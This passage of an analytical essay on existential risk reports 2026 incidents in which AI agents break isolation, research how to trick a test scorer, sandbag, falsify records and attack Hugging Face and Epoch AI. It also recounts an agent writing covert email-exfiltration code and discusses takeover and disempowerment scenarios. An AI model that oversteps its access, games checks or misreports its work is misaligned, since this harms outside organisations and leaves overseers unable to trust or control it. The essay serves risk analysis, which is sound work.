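In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task, and meant to isolate them from each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

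Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

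The agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer for any of the tasks. They didn't think they could use these answers, because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents broke into a real company's systems largely because they expected this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up.

One agent organised much of the research into cheating. Others deliberately failed their own tasks to collect information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful tests of this, though the tests were small and easily noticed. But agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. At least one agent refused to take part, and a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief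 independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes how it recognised another agent's actions as malicious.

The investigation covered mainly one week, and the researchers had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

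OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. For OpenAI this was an accident with familiar causes, such as faulty tests and ignored warnings, but Hugging Face faced an attack by hundreds of agents that cooperated and changed tactics.

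The break-in fits the argument about goals well. The agents had a narrow goal, met an obstacle, and harmed an outsider whose only connection to the test was that it held useful information. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other important issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but the argument about goals does not require a machine with a personality.

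In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. The attack is strong evidence that present methods can produce agents that get around human controls, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because nothing the agents were trying to do required anyone to die.

### How much of RAND's list exists?

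The evidence from 2026 is uneven across the four requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | None in these incidents | The July agents were trying to pass a test |
| Control of physical systems | Agents broke into several organisations' computers | Control of weapons, factories or robots |
| Persuasion and concealment | Agents falsified some records and went unnoticed for days | Large-scale deception that survives an investigation |
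| Survival without people | None in these incidents | Machines that can maintain power stations and make computer chips |

A report METR published in May supports the third row. SuanNi writes in *Can AI Go Rogue?* that METR found agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments" (copies running without permission), but that these would not withstand a thorough investigation. METR also measures the tasks AI can handle by how long they take skilled people. By May, the strongest agents could handle tasks that take people more than two working days, and on one set of programming projects they did weeks of human work in hours.

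Causing extinction would probably take far longer than two days. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as two eight-hour days. But this comparison may exaggerate the gap, because 1,200 agents can divide up a long project, as they did in July, and a system that has made a mistake can sometimes correct it.

The fourth requirement is the strongest protection at present. An AI that killed the people who run the electricity grid would soon lose its own power supply. To prevent that, it would need many capable robots, and mines and factories to replace them, not just better software. The first requirement gives less protection than it seems to, because an AI that had already taken control might cause extinction without aiming for it.

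Vermeer acknowledges that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. The first three would help against any adversary, human or not.

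### Incidents before and after July

The Hugging Face attack was the largest incident of 2026 but not the only one. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists cases in which Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model each got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In another case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The article attributes the incidents to excessive permissions, faulty infrastructure and training that rewards the wrong behaviour, rather than to malice.

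In October, the company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. They had to find the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a test owned by the research group Epoch AI. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of reporting by BleepingComputer, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. Some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

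This is weak evidence that AI systems develop dangerous goals of their own, because the agents were told never to give up. But it does show that an impossible task and repeated orders to continue can be enough to make agents work around people trying to stop them.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a stranger case, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November, in which an agent wrote programs intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist manipulation by outsiders. If so, a safety measure contributed to the fault, as Sagan found that safety measures had done in American nuclear command.

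The same article quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says that significant losses of control are already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He estimated that the damage could be hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be well below the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, though a long internet outage could also kill people.

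People can now mistake accidents for the work of an AI adversary. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, mentioned a contact who thought superintelligence might be responsible. Later explanations were a router installation at the aviation authority, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

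### Can current methods produce such a system?

In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reported that many researchers doubted that models that learn by predicting the next word would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It also described progress as slowing. OpenAI's then-latest large model was only a modest improvement and made up answers about 37% of the time.

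The claim that progress was slowing looks weak given what agents could do a year later. The doubt about general intelligence may still be right, but it is less reassuring than it used to be. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can be hard to control without surpassing people at everything. For example, the July agents broke into a company even though they misunderstood how their own test worked.

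The sceptics are right to demand evidence for every step. Sienicki and Sienicki take the risk seriously, but they insist that an AI's ability to cause serious harm does not show that the harm would become global, that people would fail to stop it, or that nobody would survive. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about whether an AI can cause serious harm, but there are only arguments about the later steps.

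### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whom Critch and Tsimerman cite, think the danger to look for is "gradual disempowerment" rather than an attack. In this scenario, people slowly lose control over the large systems they depend on, such as the economy, politics and culture.

A firm might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have, and a government might let AI draft its policies because the drafts are better. Each decision would make sense by itself. But strikes work because employers need workers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and cooperation. If machines supplied most of the labour and wealth, people would lose much of that leverage and might be unable to reverse the earlier decisions. Grey and Segerie call risks of this kind systemic, and note that they can occur without any single AI behaving badly.

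Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction, since people could permanently lose their influence while remaining alive and prosperous. They add that delegating decisions does not by itself amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right and the practical ability to take those decisions back. Gradual disempowerment could therefore be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. It doesn't fit very well as either an accident or the work of an adversary, since many people would have chosen the steps that led to it without anyone choosing the result.

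It matters for extinction because, like a takeover by force, it could leave people dependent for food, power and safety on a system that did not need them.

### Could an indifferent AI kill everyone as a side effect?

RAND argues that an AI could not be the adversary, at least in the case of deliberate heating, because someone would have to hide greenhouse gas production on that scale from human observers. This assumes that the observers could stop it. If people had already lost control, gradually or by force, an AI would not need to hide the production, and it might ruin the climate or take over the land for reasons unrelated to people.

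In Critch and Tsimerman's first story, machines cover farmland with solar panels, pollution that harms only living things goes unchecked, and food runs out. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. If panels on all of it produced an average of 20 watts per square metre, they would supply roughly 320 terawatts, or 16 times as much energy as people use today. But as in a nuclear winter, even 1% of the usual food supply could keep nearly 100 million people alive. To cause extinction, the machines would have to take almost every field, including those on remote islands, and displace fishing and other sources of food too.

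Heat is another possible side effect. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A machine economy that used 250 times as much, from nuclear reactors for example, would release about 10 watts per square metre, roughly two and a half times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That would be a catastrophe, but Vermeer's point about moving to the poles might still apply.

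Both processes would take time, but growth can be fast. Reaching 16 times today's energy use takes four doublings, and reaching 250 times takes about eight. If a machine economy as large as today's doubled every year, people would have about four years before it needed all the cropland. Survivors of an asteroid impact only have to outlast the dust, which settles within years, whereas a growing economy would keep taking whatever land was left.

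People would presumably try to stop an AI that was harming them as a side effect. If it responded by evading or killing them, it would be adapting to their resistance, and the harm would no longer be only a side effect. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the machines treat people who turn to violence as pests and quickly kill them, and the rest starve.

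## How do the probability estimates compare, and how far can they be trusted?

Nobody has observed an AI takeover or a machine economy, so the only way to estimate the probability of either is to ask people for their judgement. Researchers have done this for AI and for most of the other dangers they study. The answers sometimes differ by a factor of several hundred. Hardly any of the questions distinguish accidents from deliberate acts.

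### The main estimates

The informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for biological risks, also covered other disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom advise caution about the results, partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

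In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his own estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe within a century, which total about 1 in 6. By 2024, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but people still quote the 2020 figures.

The most elaborate exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Its definition of extinction therefore included some cases in which the species might recover.

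Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed six hazards for the US government after a 2022 law required such a study. They gave probabilities only where they thought it feasible.

| Source | Date | Period | Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
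| Sandberg and Bostrom (history) | 2008 | To 2100 | Conference participants | Extinction | 19% |
| Ord (history) | 2020 | To 2120 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | 89 superforecasters | Catastrophe / extinction | 9% / 1% |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | To 2100 | 80 experts | Catastrophe / extinction | 20% / 6% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Open-ended or 100 years | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or equally severe disempowerment, from AI only | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
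| Willis and colleagues | 2024 | Differs by hazard | RAND researchers | Catastrophe and extinction | No overall figure |

The 2008 and 2020 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 2008 conference participants thought that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology were as likely as AI to cause human extinction, which few people would say today. Even the tournament's AI forecasts are dated, because the forecasters stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

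Newer reports are hard to compare with these. The World Academy of Art and Science summarises two risk reports for 2026 as ordered lists, without probabilities. The list from the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, starts with a political revolution in the United States, and the Global Challenges Foundation's starts with climate change and the collapse of biodiversity.

Some famous numbers don't belong in the table. In 2003, Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct. The British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century, but this was an assumption for valuing future costs. Grey and Segerie list personal estimates of "doom" from AI that range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Many of these have no date, and "doom" may mean extinction,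 a collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control.

### Sorting the estimates by intention

Most surveys group risks by hazard, without separating accidents from deliberate acts. An "engineered pandemic", for example, could begin with a laboratory leak or an attack. The tournament's nuclear questions covered planned attacks, terrorism and launches in response to a false alarm, but not the accidental explosion of a weapon. Only a few published figures cover accidents alone or deliberate acts alone.

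The table below sorts the hazards by cause. In the 2008 survey, "catastrophe" means at least a billion deaths. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe to give a rough estimate of e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

| Cause | Hazard | Who | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
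|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Pandemic | Conference, 2008 | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Natural | Pathogens | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural | Events with no human cause | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Accidental | Nanotechnology accident | Conference, 2008 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Deliberate | Nanotechnology weapons | Conference, 2008 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
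| Deliberate | Nuclear terrorism | Conference, 2008 | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Mixed | Nuclear war | Conference, 2008 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Mixed | Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Mixed | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Mixed | Engineered pandemic | Conference, 2008 | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Mixed | Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
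| Mixed | AI | Conference, 2008 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Mixed | AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Mixed | AI | AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Nearly all of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate is also mixed. He gives 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

The nanotechnology estimates are the only ones here that cover both an accident and a deliberate act using the same technology. Participants in 2008 thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as an accident to kill a billion people, and also ten times as likely to kill everyone. On those figures, malice makes a disaster that kills a billion people more likely, but doesn't raise the chance that such a disaster goes on to kill everyone. This may be true only of machines that copy themselves, which could reach everyone without anybody steering them. Nobody has built such machines,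 so the estimates are weak evidence about other risks.

Participants gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing at least a million people and an engineered one 30%. But they thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as a natural one to kill a billion people and 40 times as likely to kill everyone.

Splitting the mixed figures requires a judgement that the forecasters never had to make. If half of nuclear catastrophes would start by mistake, mistakes would account for 2 percentage points of the superforecasters' 4%, slightly less than their 2.13% for AI. If the share were 90%, mistakes would account for 3.6 points, well above the AI figure.

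For extinction, how nuclear risk is split between accidents and adversaries doesn't affect which ranks higher, because the whole nuclear figure of 0.074% is only about a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. Forecasters who agreed on every number could still disagree about the ranking, because it depends on how they class a badly designed AI, which starts as an accident but ends up acting as an adversary. If it counts as an accident, accidents would probably lead for extinction as well as catastrophe, but if it counts as an adversary, adversaries would lead for extinction.

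### When the order reverses

The formula p = c × g × e allows accidents to lead for catastrophe and adversaries for extinction. To see whether published figures support such a reversal, take these invented values for one century:

| | c | g | e | Global catastrophe (c × g) | Extinction (c × g × e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.003% |
| Adversary | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.09% |

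The accident is ten times as likely to cause a global catastrophe, but the adversary is 30 times as likely to cause extinction. This is because e, the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, is 300 times as large for the adversary. Any ratio above ten would have made the adversary the more likely cause of extinction.

Some published figures support these values better than others. A 10% chance that an accident starts is believable for nuclear false alarms, since Barrett and colleagues calculated a range from about 2% a century to near certainty. The surveys didn't ask about g separately, because a question about global catastrophe already combines c and g.

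The invented values of e are harder to defend. Suppose the accident is a nuclear war and the adversary is an AI, and replace the invented values with the ratios from the tournament. The chances of catastrophe stay at 3% and 0.3%:

| Source of e | e for the accident | e for the adversary | Extinction by accident | Extinction by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.003% | 0.09% |
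| Superforecasters | 0.0185 | 0.18 | 0.056% | 0.054% |
| Experts | 0.069 | 0.25 | 0.21% | 0.075% |

The two dangers are about equally likely to cause human extinction under the superforecasters' ratios, but the accident is nearly three times as likely under the experts' ratios. So the reversal depends on nuclear winter almost always leaving survivors. The evidence on food and islands suggests it would, and I think the invented 0.001 may be closer to the truth than the experts' 0.069.

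The superforecasters' own figures reverse, because they thought a nuclear catastrophe only about twice as likely as one caused by AI, but the experts' figures don't, because they put AI first for both outcomes. A human adversary with an engineered pathogen looks much less dangerous than an AI. The superforecasters' ratio for such pathogens is about 1%, which would cut the adversary's chance of causing extinction in the example to 0.004%. Almost all of the tournament's support for a large e therefore comes from the estimates for AI.

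### Counting, modelling and asking

Astronomers and geologists can use counts to estimate how often natural hazards occur. Willis and colleagues estimated that an asteroid about 3 km wide hits Earth once every 10 million years and that a super-eruption occurs once every 15,000 years. They found estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no figure for AI because they found little data or rigorous modelling.

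Forecasts can also be checked against counts of past events. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from natural events at 0.0043%. This is about half the strictest upper limit for the same period that can be inferred from the survival of the genus *Homo*. It is also about nine times the combined rate of the largest asteroid impacts, flood basalts and exploding stars, most of which would probably leave survivors. The forecast is therefore possible but probably too high.

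Forecasters have almost no past cases from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war. Some in the tournament used the "rule of three", by which an event that has not happened in n years very likely has a yearly probability below 3/n. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear catastrophe gives a limit of 3.9% a year, which is compatible with almost any forecast for the century. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one hostile use in 77 years, or 1.3% a year. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

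Detailed models don't remove the disagreement. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, or about 0.5% a year from all causes. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for mistaken launches between the United States and Russia alone was 0.9% a year. The superforecasters' figure includes such launches, so it should be at least as high. At least one of the figures is therefore wrong, although 0.5% is well within Barrett and colleagues' range.

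For AI, a model is usually a chain of opinions. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, also lists an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a probability to each of these steps, assuming the ones before it:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do (40%).
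4. Some systems seek power and do very great harm, such as a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 14%, and Carlsmith's figure for the final catastrophe was 5%. Setting out the steps lets a critic dispute one without rejecting the rest. But small changes compound, so raising each of the four by ten percentage points would raise the product to 25%.

The value of e is a matter of opinion for every hazard, even asteroids. Astronomers can count asteroids, but they have no record of how often an industrial species survives a large impact.

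### What four months of argument changed

The tournament could not reward forecasters for being right about extinction, so it used reciprocal scoring instead. Forecasters gave their own probabilities for distant events and predicted the probabilities other experts and superforecasters would give. Those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. The institute also offered prizes for well-argued explanations, and participants discussed and revised their forecasts in teams.

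The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and for nuclear weapons it was about seven times as high. The two groups were closer on catastrophe, where the experts' nuclear estimate was only twice as high. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear war. This is plausible, since many forecasters doubted extinction because people in remote places might survive, and some doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter.

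In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side had materially changed the other's views after discussion. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

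The format may be part of the reason. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another wanted live calls instead of written comments. Better conversations might have changed some people's minds, but slow feedback does not explain why the most worried participants misjudged everyone else.

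Hadshar reports that forecasters with high reciprocal scores tended to see less risk. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, put extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. That is barely above the 0.074% the full group gave for nuclear weapons, so the reversal nearly disappears. But superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who are a small group and often talk to one another.

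### How the near-term forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

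Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change, though the median of their forecasts did better than most individuals. The institute found no significant link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction, so the results don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

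They do give a reason to think that the superforecasters' figure for AI is too low. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey. Their median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%, but it was 1% when they were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Faster progress makes that assumption more likely to be true, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would kill anyone.

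### Objections to the numbers

A figure such as 0.074% is the median of a set of guesses, and those guesses can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the tournament's public survey, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude, according to a comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, which is likely, but even a small fraction of a millionfold effect would be large.

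People who defend numerical estimates can answer that verbal ones are worse. Two people may both call extinction "very unlikely" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million, and not discover that they disagree until they write down a figure. This is a good reason to use numbers for large differences, such as the one between a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction, but it gives little reason to trust a fivefold difference, like the one between the estimates for AI and nuclear weapons.

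The choice of respondents is also a problem. People who attend a conference on global catastrophic risks probably worry about them more than most. According to a reader of the announcement who quotes the full tournament report, about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction. Some of the groups were also tiny, with only 13 nuclear experts answering the main nuclear questions.

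Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. General pessimism therefore raises all the figures but affects their ranking less. Ord, the experts and the superforecasters disagree widely about the size of the risks, but all rank AI above nuclear weapons as a threat to the human species or its future. However, a group that worries about AI in particular, as many effective altruists do, could distort the ranking too.

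Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody will ever get that feedback about extinction. Reciprocal scoring doesn't provide it, because it rewards people for knowing what others believe, even if everyone is mistaken. The best alternative is to test forecasts of events that would precede extinction. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including one on the deadly use of a nuclear weapon. Such tests can improve estimates of c and perhaps g, but they provide almost no information about e, which largely determines whether accidents or adversaries are more likely to cause extinction.

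Finally, surveys may lead people to focus on vivid agents and overlook dull causes. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that people overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and that describing a danger in more detail can make it seem more likely. Their survey listed superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons, but not a long power failure. Invited to add other risks, respondents suggested, among other things, bad crisis management and a decline in quality assurance, neither of which involves a hostile agent.

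The omission matters less for extinction, because a blackout or a failed harvest would probably leave survivors. The superforecasters also didn't always rate vivid agents as the greatest risk, since they ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe. They put the overall probability of extinction at 1%, about twice the sum of their figures for the separate hazards, 0.47%. Medians don't have to add up, but the difference could reflect causes that nobody listed and combinations of hazards, such as a pandemic during a long blackout.
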